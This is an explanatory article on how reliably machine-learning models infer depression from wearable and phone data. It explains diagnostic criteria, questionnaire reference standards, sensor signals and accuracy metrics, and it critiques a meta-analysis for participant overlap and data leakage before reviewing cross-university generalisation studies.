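# Inferring depression from passive body data: how reliable it is and how it can be misused

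## What is being inferred, and from what data?

Passive sensing uses devices such as smartwatches, phones, microphones and electrode headsets to record signals such as movement, heart rate, sleep or voice without asking the person to do anything. Developers use artificial intelligence (AI), mostly machine-learning models, to estimate depression, stress or mood from these recordings. The field is also called digital phenotyping or personal sensing. Part of its appeal is that a watch records day and night without relying on the person's memory or willingness to answer, as a questionnaire does.

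Researchers hope to find a biomarker (a measurable feature of the body that indicates a condition, as blood sugar does for diabetes) for depression. No laboratory test for depression exists, and clinicians diagnose it from what people report and how well they are functioning. In practice, a model that estimates depression from watch data therefore predicts how the wearer would score on a questionnaire or be assessed in an interview, and any flaws in those methods carry over to its estimates.

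### Depression as a diagnosis

Two manuals, the American Psychiatric Association's DSM-5-TR and the World Health Organization's ICD-11, set the criteria for depression. According to *Depression*, a clinical overview for *The Lancet* by Malhi, Bell and colleagues (2026), both require a person to have at least five symptoms most of the time for at least two weeks, and the symptoms must impair daily functioning. The principal symptoms are low mood and anhedonia (loss of interest or pleasure), and the DSM requires at least one of them. The others are changes in sleep, changes in appetite or weight, agitation or slowing of movement, fatigue, poor concentration, feelings of worthlessness or guilt, and thoughts of death or suicide. The ICD-11 adds hopelessness.

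Very different illnesses can fit this rule. It requires at least five of nine symptoms, including at least one principal symptom, which allows 227 combinations. Some criteria also cover opposites. According to *Methods for quantifying the heterogeneity of psychopathology* (2023), insomnia and oversleeping satisfy the same criterion, and agitation and slowing satisfy another. Any two patients must share at least one criterion because each meets at least five of the nine, but if they share only the sleep criterion, one may have insomnia while the other oversleeps. A developer who measures sleep therefore can't look for change in only one direction.

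Trained clinicians also disagree about who meets the criteria. In the DSM-5 field trials, their agreement on major depression had a kappa of only 0.28, as Paribello, Isayeva and colleagues (2026) note in *The relevance of phenotypic definition in treatment resistant forms*. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

"Depression" can mean the disorder, which is the illness over a person's lifetime, or an episode, which is an acute period of it. Malhi and colleagues estimate that most episodes in the community last two to six months, with a real chance of further episodes. Someone can therefore have the disorder but be well in a given week.

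Depression is distinct from passing emotions and ordinary stress. WHO's public overview, *Depression*, separates it from regular mood changes by its persistence, with an episode lasting most of the day, nearly every day, for at least two weeks. Anger may last minutes, and strain before a deadline may last a week. Stress can help bring on a depressive episode, which is one reason people confuse the two. General practitioners who are unsure often use watchful waiting, taking days or weeks to see whether a crisis passes and to check for medical causes such as anaemia or an underactive thyroid. A wristband that picks up a racing pulse in a meeting has detected arousal, but that reading does not show whether the wearer has been low for two weeks.

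### The questionnaire and the interview

The most common depression screening questionnaire is the Patient Health Questionnaire-9, or PHQ-9. *Accuracy of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 for screening to detect major depression* (Negeri, Levis and colleagues, 2021) describes its nine items, each of which corresponds to one DSM symptom. Respondents rate how often each symptom has bothered them over the past two weeks, from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"), giving a total between 0 and 27. The usual cut-off for further assessment is a total of 10 or more.

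In the Structured Clinical Interview for DSM (SCID), a clinician can rephrase questions, probe unclear answers and judge whether a symptom is really present. The Composite International Diagnostic Interview (CIDI) is fully scripted, so interviewers without clinical training can give it. The MINI is a shorter scripted interview that is deliberately overinclusive. The reference standard is whichever instrument researchers judge a model against.

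The questionnaire and the interview can give different results for the same person for several reasons. Screening cut-offs are deliberately set to include people who may not be depressed, in the expectation that someone will follow up. The nine scored items also leave out functional impairment and medical causes. And the total doesn't show which symptoms produced it, a problem that *Depression sum-scores don't add up* (2015) discusses at length. The parent of a newborn might score 10, with 3 for broken sleep, 3 for tiredness, 2 for appetite and 2 for concentration, but have neither low mood nor loss of interest. A DSM depressive episode requires at least one of those two symptoms.

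*Patient Health Questionnaire-9 scores do not accurately estimate depression prevalence* (Levis, Benedetti and colleagues, 2020) pooled 44 studies in which 9,242 people completed both the PHQ-9 questionnaire and the SCID, a diagnostic interview. The questionnaire's usual cut-off classified 24.6% of them as depressed, compared with 12.1% by the interview. A cut-off of 14 came closest to the interview on average, but the match varied too much between studies to use it as a correction.

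Two measures of depression may give similar totals but identify different people. *Current major depressive syndrome measured with the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 (PHQ-9)* (Maske, Busch and colleagues, 2015) compared a stricter way of scoring the PHQ-9, which counts symptoms as the DSM does, with the CIDI interview in 4,282 adults in Germany. 2.7% met the criteria on the questionnaire and 3.9% in the interview, but only 1.5% met both. Small differences in wording explain some of this. The PHQ-9 does not require low mood to last most of the day. The CIDI measure included people who had had a full episode in the past year and still had some symptoms in the last fortnight, so it probably included some who had partly recovered.

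The meaning of a claim about sensors therefore depends on the reference standard used. De Angel, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *Digital health tools for the passive monitoring of depression*, counted 15 measures of depression across the 51 studies they reviewed. A model that predicts a PHQ-9 total of 10 or more is not predicting the same thing as a model that predicts a SCID diagnosis, even if both developers call it "depression".

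### The signals, and what else changes them

Symptoms have to be inferred from sensor data because no sensor measures them. De Angel and colleagues describe this inference as a chain from the sensor to a feature (a number that summarises the recording), then to a behaviour, and finally to a possible symptom. Each link is open to other explanations.

Wrist movement is the simplest case. An accelerometer in the watch measures acceleration along three axes, and software uses this to estimate steps, activity levels and the daily rhythm of activity, meaning when it peaks and how much it differs between day and night. Fatigue, slowed movement and loss of interest could all reduce activity or flatten its rhythm, while agitation could increase activity. Other things could also change activity, such as a desk job, a heatwave, caring for a toddler or a sprained ankle.

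A watch's software infers sleep from stillness, often together with heart rate and light, so a person who lies awake without moving can be recorded as asleep. Typical features are time in bed, the number of awakenings, how much bedtimes vary, and sleep efficiency, which is time asleep divided by time in bed. Disturbed sleep is a symptom of depression, so sleep data is more closely linked to depression than most other signals are, but night shifts, alcohol, noisy neighbours and small children also disturb sleep.

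Heart rate variability is the variation in time between one heartbeat and the next, which occurs even at rest. Van Assche and Schiweck (2026) describe the physiology in *Resting State Heart Rate Variability in Depression*. Without signals from the nervous system, the heart would beat about 100 to 110 times a minute. The vagus nerve, the main nerve of the body's "rest and digest" system, slows it to around 60 to 80, and the sympathetic system speeds it up again under stress. Higher variability generally goes with a body that adapts readily to demands. One theory is that in people prone to depression, the front of the brain has weaker control over the regions involved in emotion and stress, and that weaker vagal control of the heart is a by-product.

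A common measure of heart rate variability is the root mean square of successive differences, or RMSSD. If four intervals between heartbeats last 800, 850, 820 and 860 milliseconds, the successive differences are 50, −30 and 40. Their squares average about 1,667, and the square root of that is about 41 milliseconds. Real recordings contain hundreds of beats. Van Assche and Schiweck report average values well above 50 milliseconds in young people and below 28 from the age of 65, so age alone can change RMSSD substantially. Sex, weight, fitness, breathing rate and antidepressants also affect it. The best recordings come from an electrocardiogram in a person at rest, whereas most watches shine light into the skin and track the pulse of blood beneath it.

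Skin conductance rises with sweating, which the sympathetic nervous system drives, because damp skin carries a small current more easily. *Digital Phenotyping for Differential Diagnosis of Major Depressive Episode* (2023) distinguishes a slowly drifting level from quick responses to events, and relates the signal more to how intense an emotion is than to whether it is pleasant. Both components tend to be lower in depression, particularly in patients whose movements have slowed. Anxiety and stress raise conductance, according to *Use of physiological signals, behavioral data, and processing algorithms in electronic devices* (2026), so someone who is both anxious and depressed, which is common, may show either pattern or neither. Heat also raises conductance, because sweating is one of the body's earliest responses to it. Placement matters too, because the wrist, where people wear the device,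 has a lower density of sweat glands than the palm.

Developers who use voice data usually analyse the sound rather than the words. They measure pitch and how much it varies, loudness, speaking rate, and the length of pauses. Speech needs fine control of breath, larynx and tongue, and the slowing that some depressed people experience could make it flatter and more halting. Similar effects can come from a cold, a bad night's sleep, the microphone, the room, the language, or whether the person is reading aloud or chatting to a friend.

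Electroencephalography (EEG) records the summed electrical activity of large groups of brain cells through electrodes on the scalp. Researchers measure the strength of the signal at different frequencies and the coordination between brain regions, hoping that altered mood regulation affects these features. The voltages are tiny, and blinking, jaw tension and drowsiness all show up in the recording, sometimes more strongly than the activity of interest. The headset also has to sit in the same place each time.

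Phones add data about behaviour rather than the body, such as location, screen unlocks, calls and app use. Developers usually combine these data with body signals. De Angel and colleagues give the example of a phone's position data, which software converts into time spent at home. A rise might indicate social withdrawal or lack of energy, but it might also reflect a new remote job.

### One week of watch data, from wrist to flag

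*Smart Devices and Multimodal Systems for Mental Health Monitoring* (Caragață, Hnatiuc and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual steps as cleaning the signal, extracting features and running a model, in that order. Data from Ines, an invented wearer who is a 38-year-old accountant, can go through the same steps.

If her watch samples movement 30 times a second on three axes, it records about 54 million raw numbers a week, not counting data from the optical sensor. Software discards the hours when the watch was on its charger and the periods when her arm moved too much for a clean pulse reading. It then reduces the remaining data to a few features, in this case four weekly averages.

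A model then combines the features into a score. This example uses logistic regression, one of the simplest models in use, with invented weights. The score starts at −2.0 and rises by 0.5 for each hour in bed above eight, 0.06 for each percentage point of sleep efficiency below 90, 0.3 for each thousand daily steps below 8,000, and 0.02 for each millisecond of RMSSD below 40. Values on the other side of these thresholds lower the score at the same rates.

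| Feature | Ines's usual week | This week | Added to the sum this week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in bed per night | 7.5 hours | 9 hours | 0.5 |
| Sleep efficiency | 91% | 80% | 0.6 |
| Steps per day | 8,200 | 5,000 | 0.9 |
| RMSSD at night | 41 ms | 35 ms | 0.1 |

The additions come to 2.1, which brings the sum z to 0.1. The formula 1/(1 + e^−z) converts z into a score between 0 and 1, here 0.52. In her usual week the score would be 0.08. The developer has set the threshold at 0.50, so the system flags her as probably depressed or at risk. With a threshold of 0.60, it would not have flagged her.

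The developer obtained the weights by fitting the model to data from earlier participants who had worn the watch and filled in the PHQ-9, not by deriving them from a theory of depression. Ines's 0.52 therefore means that her week resembles the weeks of people who scored 10 or more, but flu could have produced much the same table. More elaborate models, such as neural networks, can learn their own features from nearly raw signals, but they also depend on labels from a questionnaire or an interview.

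Thresholds can also be relative to the person's own past. In *From run-to-failure to condition-based care*, El Alaoui (2026) sketches an openly speculative protocol that counts a drop in RMSSD only if it exceeds one standard deviation and lasts at least two weeks, so Ines's single bad week would not qualify.

### Three tasks under one name

"Detecting depression" can refer to any of three tasks, and success at one says little about the others.

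Telling depressed people from others is a comparison between people, so the developer needs one stretch of data and one label per participant. Stable differences between participants help even if they have little to do with mood. If the depressed participants in a sample happen to be older or less fit, their lower heart rate variability (measured by RMSSD) will help separate them from the rest.

Tracking symptoms means comparing the same person at different times. Suppose Ines's PHQ-9 total rises from 6 in March to 13 in May. A useful tracker would have to give her a higher score in May, and her age and general fitness cannot help it do so because they hardly changed. The developer therefore needs repeated questionnaires from the same people. A model that distinguishes between people quite well may still fail to track changes in any one of them.

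Forecasting an episode is harder to set up because researchers have to follow people who are well, wait for some of them to fall ill, and use only the recordings from before that point. The onset is hard to date, since symptoms often build gradually and, as Paribello and colleagues describe, wax and wane. If the recordings include the first two weeks of symptoms, the model is detecting an episode that has already begun.

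### Sensitivity, specificity and AUC

Suppose a model assesses 200 people, of whom 50 are depressed by the reference standard. The counts are invented.

| | Depressed | Not depressed |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 15 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 135 |
| Total | 50 | 150 |

Sensitivity is the share of depressed people whom the test flags, here 40 of 50, or 0.80. Specificity is the share of people without depression whom it leaves unflagged, here 135 of 150, or 0.90. The chance that a flagged person is depressed depends on both figures and on how common depression is in the group. Lowering the test's threshold usually raises sensitivity but reduces specificity. A lower threshold might flag 46 of the 50 depressed people but also 45 of the 150 others, for a sensitivity of 0.92 and a specificity of 0.70.

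Negeri and colleagues estimated that the PHQ-9, with a cut-off of 10, has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.85 each when compared with clinician-led interviews like the SCID. A sensor model that reproduced the questionnaire's results perfectly would still miss about 15% of the people whom such an interview identifies as depressed.

Many studies instead report a single figure, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC. It is the chance that a model scores a random depressed person above a random non-depressed one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose three depressed people score 0.71, 0.64 and 0.35, and three non-depressed people score 0.52, 0.30 and 0.20. The depressed person scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. This calculation uses only the order of the scores, not a threshold. Anyone using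 the model to flag people still has to choose a threshold, and readers can't tell from the AUC alone how many people the model will wrongly flag.

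## How accurate do published studies say wearables are, and what are the figures made of?

The most recent pooled estimate is high. In *The Performance of Wearable Device–Based Artificial Intelligence in Detecting Depression*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched four databases up to May 2025 and combined 16 studies in a meta-analysis, a statistical average across studies. They found a sensitivity of 0.89, a specificity of 0.93 and an AUC of 0.96 for telling depressed people from others. Among 200 people of whom 50 are depressed, a model with that accuracy would miss five or six cases and wrongly flag 10 or 11 people. By these figures, it would outperform the PHQ-9, for which Negeri and colleagues found a sensitivity and specificity of 0.85.

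The figures for depressive episodes were weaker, with a sensitivity of 0.86 and a specificity of 0.65. At that specificity, a model wrongly flags about a third of cases without an episode. Liu and colleagues call this task prediction, but the participants in both underlying studies already had depression, so it seems closer to tracking symptoms than to forecasting a first episode in someone who is well. The figures also rest on only three results from those two studies. For the larger study, the review's table counts all 201 samples as positive, which must be an error because calculating specificity requires negative cases.

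The detection results vary too much for their average to show how accurate any particular model is. I², the share of the variation between results that goes beyond chance, was about 97% for both sensitivity and specificity, and 75% is already considered high. Liu and colleagues also excluded 32 papers, twice as many as they included, because those papers did not report enough to reconstruct the numbers of right and wrong answers.

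### Ten studies of the same 55 people

Most of the detection studies analysed one small public dataset, Depresjon. It contains wrist-movement recordings from 55 adults in Bergen, Norway, who wore an activity watch for about 13 days on average. Of these, 23 were patients with unipolar or bipolar depression and 32 were healthy controls. *Actigraphic registration of motor activity reveals a more structured behavioural pattern* (Berle, Hauge and colleagues, 2010) first reported the recordings in a comparison of depression and schizophrenia. Because the dataset is public, researchers often test new algorithms on it. *Convolutional Neural Network for Depression and Schizophrenia Detection* used it as recently as 2025.

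Liu and colleagues count 11 Depresjon studies, but their study table supports only ten. The eleventh, *Predicting Depression in Adolescents Using Mobile and Wearable Sensors* (Mullick, Radovic and colleagues, 2022), instead studied American adolescents and also had 55 participants.

The review reports a total of 1,189 patients, but that number includes healthy controls, and the rows of the study table add up to 1,159. The total also counts many people more than once. Nine rows list the same 55 Depresjon participants. A tenth row, for *Classification of Depressive and Schizophrenic Episodes Using Night-Time Motor Activity Signal* (Rodríguez-Ruiz, Galván-Tejada and colleagues, 2022), lists 109 participants because the study added Psykose, a sister dataset with 22 schizophrenia patients and 32 controls. Those controls are the same 32 people as in Depresjon, so the study had only 77 participants.

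| Studies in the meta-analysis | Participants listed | Different people |
|---|---|---|
| Nine that use Depresjon alone | 495 | 55 |
| One that uses Depresjon and Psykose | 109 | 22 more |
| Four other detection studies | 239 | 239 |
| Two studies of depressive episodes | 316 | 316 |
| Total | 1,159 | 632 |

The total of 632 is correct only if the six studies outside Depresjon had no participants in common. This is likely, because they took place in five countries and the two from Japan had different research teams. For detection alone, the table lists 843 participants, but these are 316 different people, including the 22 with schizophrenia.

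The review's 13,593 samples are not independent either. A sample can be a person, a day or an hour, depending on the study, and 11,953 of them (88%) come from the ten Depresjon studies. Liu and colleagues also entered a separate result for each algorithm a study tried, so the 29 "datasets" in the detection analysis do not represent 29 groups of people.

Repetition makes an average look more certain than it is, though it does not in itself push the average up or down. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity, 0.83 to 0.93, was calculated as if the 29 results were independent, but many of them describe the same two weeks for the same 23 patients. If those patients were unusual in some way, all of these results would be affected.

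The overlap also makes the comparisons within the review hard to interpret. Liu and colleagues report that accuracy was higher in prospective studies than in retrospective ones, and higher with several types of sensor data than with activity alone. They also found that accuracy differed between studies that used the MADRS, a depression scale completed by clinicians, and studies that used another reference standard. But the retrospective studies, the activity-only studies and the MADRS studies are the same ten papers, the ones that use Depresjon. All three comparisons are therefore between those ten papers and the rest, so they can't show which of the differences affects accuracy.

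The four detection studies that didn't use Depresjon reported even better results than those that did, which is evidence against the idea that reusing the dataset made the pooled figures so high. But these four studies were small, with between 20 and 86 participants each. Small samples are common in this field. The median in the review by De Angel and colleagues was 58 participants, and researchers rarely justified their sample sizes.

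Liu and colleagues list the retrospective designs, the differing reference standards and the reliance on one public dataset as limitations, and they conclude that the models cannot yet serve as an independent diagnostic tool. All their pooled figures come from internal validation, in which researchers test a model on part of the same dataset they used to build it. Liu and colleagues call the scarcity of external validation (tests on people, places or years not used to build the model) a critical barrier to clinical use.

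Their ratings of the evidence are more generous than these caveats suggest. Using PROBAST+AI, a standard checklist for prediction models, they judged seven of the 16 studies at high risk of bias in how the researchers had tested their models, six at low risk and three unclear. The abstract nevertheless describes the overall risk as "low to moderate". They also rated the certainty of the episode figures as high, despite having only three results.

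### Recognising the person instead of the illness

Internal validation can be fair or very misleading, depending on how researchers divide the data. Suppose 55 people each provide 13 days of recordings, or 715 days in all. In a subject-wise split, all of a person's days go into either the training set or the test set. In a record-wise split, researchers divide the 715 days at random, so almost everyone has days in both sets.

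A record-wise split can put days from the same participant in both the training and test sets, so the model can learn individual participants' habits. If one participant gets up at five, sits still all morning and walks a dog at nine in the evening, and all of that person's training days are labeled "depressed", the model can label their test days correctly without having learned anything about depression. This is a form of data leakage, in which information from the test data reaches the model during training and inflates its measured accuracy.

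*The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* (Saeb, Lonini and colleagues, 2017) uses walking speed and Parkinson's disease to illustrate the problem. In its example, two healthy people walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and two patients walk at 0.6 and 0.2. Speed is a poor guide to the disease in this group, so a model tested on people who weren't in its training data will be right about half the time. But if nine of each person's ten walks are in the training set, the model can learn that whoever walks at exactly 0.4 metres per second is healthy, and it will score 100% on the remaining walks.

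They then ran both kinds of test on real data, phone recordings of 30 people doing six activities such as sitting, walking and climbing stairs. The record-wise error was about 2%, however many people they included. The subject-wise error was 27% with two people and fell to about 7% with all 30.

The researchers then used a simulation to compare both methods' estimates with the true error. They created artificial patients and healthy people, trained models on them, and tested the models on ten new artificial people. The subject-wise estimate was close to the true error, while the record-wise estimate was far too low. The gap was widest when there were few participants, because a small number of people are easy to tell apart.

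Saeb and colleagues also reviewed 62 papers that used phones or wearable sensors to predict clinical outcomes, and found that 28 had made the mistake of splitting their data by record. The median error in those papers was 5.6%, compared with 13% in the papers that had split by subject. Other researchers cited the two groups about equally often.

In a published exchange, *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies* (2017), Max Little questioned whether subject-wise testing could replace record-wise testing. The reply was that, on a small dataset, a record-wise test would let a model diagnose Parkinson's disease from the length of people's noses. The reply also covers symptom tracking, where a model is meant to be tailored to one user. Such a model needs earlier data from the same person, but randomly splitting that person's records also gives it later data, which no real system would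 have. A fair test trains the model on a person's earlier data and tests it on what came afterward.

Researchers have tested models on Depresjon in different ways, which shows how much the choice of test may matter. Jakobsen, Garcia-Ceja and colleagues (2020), in *Applying machine learning in motor activity time series*, used a strict version of the subject-wise method. They trained each model on 54 people, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for all 55. The model classified each of that person's days, and the person was given whichever label most of the days received. Their best model correctly classified 15 of the 23 patients and 25 of the 32 controls, for a sensitivity of 0.65 and a specificity of 0.78. Its overall accuracy was about 73%, compared with about 58% for calling everyone healthy.

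Their abstract gives higher figures, 0.82 and 0.84, from a second run in which Jakobsen and colleagues left out six patients whom five versions of their models had all misclassified. The six had moved about as much as the controls. The researchers argue that these patients probably had depression without slowed movement, which produces a different activity pattern, and deny removing them to make the task easier. This is plausible, but a clinic could not know in advance whom to leave out. If the six count as missed cases, the second model found 14 of 23 patients, a sensitivity of 0.61.

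Zanella-Calzada, Galván-Tejada and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Extraction in Motor Activity Signal*, reported a sensitivity of 0.867 and a specificity of 0.919 on the same dataset. They count 4,125 "subjects", by which they mean hourly records. They say these records came from nine people, the first five patients and the first four controls, although Liu and colleagues list 55 participants for this study. The model was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. The researchers estimated its error on records left out of each tree's training, but those came from the same nine people as the training records.

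Rodríguez-Ruiz and colleagues pooled everyone's hours into one table before splitting the data 70–30 for training and testing. Using only night-time data, they reported 98% accuracy in classifying each hour as coming from a depressed, schizophrenic or healthy person. Their description suggests that they scaled the recordings by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation of the wearer's diagnostic class, which would be a further leak because the scaling depends on the diagnosis.

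If they did what this definition says, the diagnosis would be visible in the data. For Depresjon, Jakobsen and colleagues give a mean of 190 and a standard deviation of 301 for patients, and 287 and 405 for controls. A minute without movement has a raw value of 0, which would become about −0.63 for every patient and −0.71 for every control. People are still for much of the night, so a model could learn to use those two values to tell the groups apart. The method would be useless for a new wearer, because choosing which mean to subtract requires knowing the diagnosis.

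An earlier paper from the same group, also based on night-time recordings from Depresjon, has the highest detection figures in the meta-analysis, 0.99 for both sensitivity and specificity. Better features and algorithms might explain some of the gap between 0.65 and 0.99, but differences between patients cannot, because all these studies used data from the same 23 patients.

Leakage can also come from tuning. Most models have settings that researchers choose by trial and error, such as the number of trees in a random forest. Saeb and colleagues warn that researchers very often pick the settings that give the lowest error on the whole dataset, including the part they later use as the test. Researchers can avoid this by setting aside part of the training data for tuning and not using the test set until the end.

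### Patients and hospital staff

Even a well-run subject-wise test will overstate a model's accuracy if the two groups are unusually easy to tell apart. The Depresjon controls were 23 hospital employees, five students and four primary care patients without serious medical or psychiatric symptoms, according to *Seasonality in mood disorders*. Jakobsen and colleagues add that most of the controls were hospital staff who worked shifts, and that none had a history of affective or psychotic disorder. The patients all met the criteria for major depression. Five were in hospital, and most were unemployed or economically inactive.

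A model trained on these groups may partly be detecting who has a job. A nurse can walk for much of a shift, and someone without work may move less whether or not they are depressed. Jakobsen and colleagues mention employment as a possible reason for the patients' lower activity. Medication is another possible reason. Of the 23 patients, 15 were taking antidepressants, some along with mood stabilisers or antipsychotics, and the dataset has no medical information on the controls.

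The design also leaves out the people who would make screening difficult in practice, such as those with a few symptoms, a recent bereavement, chronic pain or a different psychiatric illness. In Berle and colleagues' original comparison, for example, average activity was 286 units in the controls, 187 in the patients with depression and 153 in the patients with schizophrenia. Depressed patients differed from controls by about 1.2 standard deviations, but from patients with schizophrenia by only about 0.5. A rule that flags people with low activity would therefore flag patients with schizophrenia even more often than depressed ones.

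This may help explain why specificity in Liu and colleagues' review fell from 0.93 for detection to 0.65 for episodes. Most of the people the model had to leave unflagged were healthy volunteers in the detection studies, but patients who were not in an episode in the episode studies. Liu and colleagues similarly suggest that these patients' complex symptoms and other illnesses produce overlapping signals. They also point to irregular wearing of the devices, and two studies are too few to separate the explanations.

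### How far apart the groups are

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by comparing how much depressed people differ from others on a single measurement, without using a model. Lee, Kang and Lee (2026), in *The Role of Digital Biomarkers in Physiological Signal-Based Depression Assessment*, reviewed 132 studies with 57,852 participants. They could pool results from only 22 of them, with 6,947 participants, and each average is based on even fewer.

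| Measurement | Studies (people) | Average difference in depressed people | 95% confidence interval | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken to fall asleep | 5 (292) | 4.75 minutes longer | 2.46 to 7.04 | 0.01 to 10.27 |
| Time in bed | 3 (236) | 31.81 minutes longer | 18.22 to 45.39 | 2.28 to 55.16 |
| Activity counts | 5 (462) | 0.71 standard deviations lower | 0.09 to 1.33 lower | 2.18 lower to 0.71 higher |

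The confidence interval shows how precisely researchers know the average difference across all studies. The prediction interval shows where the true difference in a new setting would probably fall, so anyone planning to use the measurement somewhere new needs that one. For activity, the prediction interval includes zero, so depressed people may be far less active than other people in some settings and more active in others.

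On average, depressed people also had lower sleep efficiency, a faster heart rate and less variation in the time between heartbeats, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Results for the other markers were inconsistent.

The activity result is a standardised difference, meaning the gap between two averages measured in standard deviations. If activity follows a bell curve of the same width in both groups, a difference of d means that the curves overlap by 2Φ(−d/2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. For d = 0.71, the overlap is 72%, and about a quarter of depressed people would be more active than the average person without depression.

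Under the same assumption, a single measurement can achieve an AUC of Φ(d/√2), and a threshold halfway between the two averages gives a sensitivity and a specificity of Φ(d/2) each.

| Standardised difference | Overlap | AUC | Sensitivity and specificity at the halfway point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 (activity, pooled by Lee and colleagues) | 72% | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| 1.2 (activity, Depresjon) | 55% | 0.80 | 0.73 |
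| 2.48 (needed for an AUC of 0.96) | 22% | 0.96 | 0.89 |

Jakobsen and colleagues reported a sensitivity of 0.65 and a specificity of 0.78. These average about 0.72, almost exactly what the difference in average activity between the two groups would produce by itself, so their neural networks seem to have added little to a simple measure of how much people moved. For both figures to reach 0.99, the groups' averages would have to be more than 4.6 standard deviations apart.

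A model can do better than any single measurement by combining several. If the measurements are independent, the combined difference is the square root of the sum of their squared differences. Reaching an AUC of 0.96 would then take about 12 independent signals, each as informative as activity. Wearables provide far fewer, because their signals are closely related. Someone who spends longer in bed, for example, also takes fewer steps and has a lower average heart rate.

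Lee and colleagues conclude that their results support personalised models that combine several signals. Their averages show that no single marker is enough, but they did not pool any tests of combined or personalised models. They also had serious concerns that participants in the diagnostic accuracy studies did not resemble the people on whom clinicians would use the test. Of the 73 case-control studies, 70 did not compare the people who took part with those who declined.

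### A fairer test, on students

One recent study avoids both record-wise splitting and the contrast between patients and healthy volunteers. For *Student Mental Health Screening via Fitbit Data Collected During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2026), Lopez, Hickey and colleagues gave Fitbit watches to 166 students at one American university between May 2020 and May 2021. Students filled in a ten-item depression questionnaire, the CES-D-10, every month, and 53.7% scored at or above its cut-off. The depressed and non-depressed participants therefore came from the same student body, with a full range of scores between them. The researchers analysed the 88 students who had at least one unbroken week of data, and they tested each model on students whose data had not been used to train it.

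They report balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The best result for depression was 0.70, from a model that used estimates of calories burned. The equivalent figures are 0.91 for Liu and colleagues' pooled results and 0.72 for Jakobsen and colleagues' first run. The two studies that kept people separate got similar results, despite using different devices, participants and definitions of depression.

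Even 0.70 is probably too optimistic. Lopez and colleagues tried six types of model on six sets of inputs, summarised over six lengths of time, which makes 216 combinations for depression alone. The highest of 216 results will usually owe something to luck. The calorie data reached 0.70 when summed over eight-hour blocks, but only 0.50 over four-hour blocks and 0.55 over twelve-hour blocks. It is hard to see why depression would be detectable over eight hours but not over four or twelve.

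The main figure in the abstract is a different measure, an F1 score of 0.78 for depression. F1 combines sensitivity with the share of flags that are correct, and it is higher when the condition is more common. If 53.7% of the cases are positive, a system that flags every student will have an F1 of 0.70 without using any data. One of the models that reached 0.78, based on distance travelled, had a balanced accuracy of only 0.58.

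Combining all the Fitbit data made the results worse, with a best balanced accuracy of 0.55. The researchers recommend using a single type of data, such as sleep or heart rate. With only 88 students, a model given more inputs is more likely to pick up chance patterns. Adding sensors therefore does not guarantee a better model, at least with the sample sizes usual in this field.

The students in each test attended the same university as those in the training data, during the same year of the pandemic. Many of them probably lived under similar restrictions, with similar term dates and exam periods, so a model could have learned patterns that hold only under those conditions.

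## Do the results hold up in new people, places and years?

A clinic or employer that buys a model will use it on people from elsewhere, often with different devices and always in a later year.

Researchers can retrain an existing algorithm on a new group to see whether the method works elsewhere. They can also test the finished model on a new group without retraining it. This is called external validation, and it is closer to what a buyer would do.

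### Nine algorithms at two universities

For *GLOBEM* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022), two research groups followed undergraduates at two American universities for ten weeks in spring 2018 and again in spring 2019. The four datasets, one for each university and year, cover 155, 218, 93 and 152 students, with more than 500 different people in all. Phones recorded location, screen use, activity and sleep, and students at one university also wore a Fitbit. In most of the datasets, students filled in the PHQ-4 every week, a form with two questions on depression and two on anxiety. A total above 2 counted as at least mild depression.

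The researchers rebuilt nine published depression algorithms, retrained them on each dataset and tested them on students left out of the training. Balanced accuracy averaged about 19 percentage points lower than in the original papers. Three of the algorithms exceeded 60% at predicting depression at the end of term, but none reached 60% at predicting it week by week. Part of the drop may be due to the rebuilding, because the original code was often unavailable and the team had to leave out Bluetooth, call and audio data that the two universities had not both collected.

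They then trained each algorithm on three datasets and tested it on the fourth. The balanced accuracy of the best of the nine fell from 58.8% to 52.0%. Missing sensors can't explain this second drop, because both tests used the same features. In a group of 100 depressed and 100 well students, 52.0% means labeling 104 correctly, while giving everyone the same label would get 100 right.

Computer scientists have developed methods for this problem, called domain generalisation, mostly for images and text. One method trains a model alongside a second network that predicts which dataset each record came from, and rewards the model for making that prediction impossible. This is meant to leave only patterns common to all the datasets. Xu and colleagues tried eight such methods in 15 versions. None scored above 52.0% on a new dataset, and the method with the second network scored 50.0%, the same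 as giving everyone a single label.

Xu and colleagues' own method, Reorder, had the best result, at 55.2%. It cuts four weeks of data into ten pieces, shuffles them, and trains the model to restore the order while learning to detect depression. This should make the model learn how one day of a routine leads into the next. They describe the gain as incremental and the result as far from usable in practice.

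These figures look worse than those for Depresjon partly because separating students with mild symptoms from students with almost none is harder than separating patients from healthy hospital staff. Most of the drop in accuracy appeared before any model was tested outside the campus where it was trained. The nine algorithms lost about 19 points when the researchers retrained them on new students, and the best of them lost about seven more when it was tested on a new dataset.

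### The same university through the pandemic

Ethics rules prevented the two groups from publishing all their data, so Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *GLOBEM Dataset*, released data from one of the universities, covering 497 different people from 2018 to 2021. They tested 18 of the original study's 19 algorithms on it. These were the nine earlier depression algorithms, the eight domain-generalisation methods and Reorder, but not a second new method that grouped similar students together. Later papers often give the count as 18, including *PULSE* (2026), which describes many of the results on new datasets as near chance.

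| Balanced accuracy in the four-year data | Best earlier algorithm | Best domain-generalisation method | Reorder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same students, later weeks of the same term | 0.691 | 0.584 | 0.626 |
| A year left out of training | 0.536 | 0.521 | 0.547 |
| Trained before COVID and tested after, or the reverse | 0.528 | 0.516 | 0.525 |
| Students who returned, in a different year | 0.565 | 0.534 | 0.573 |

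The algorithm that scored 0.691 on later weeks had been trained on earlier weeks from the same students. It scored 0.502 on students from a year that was not in its training data.

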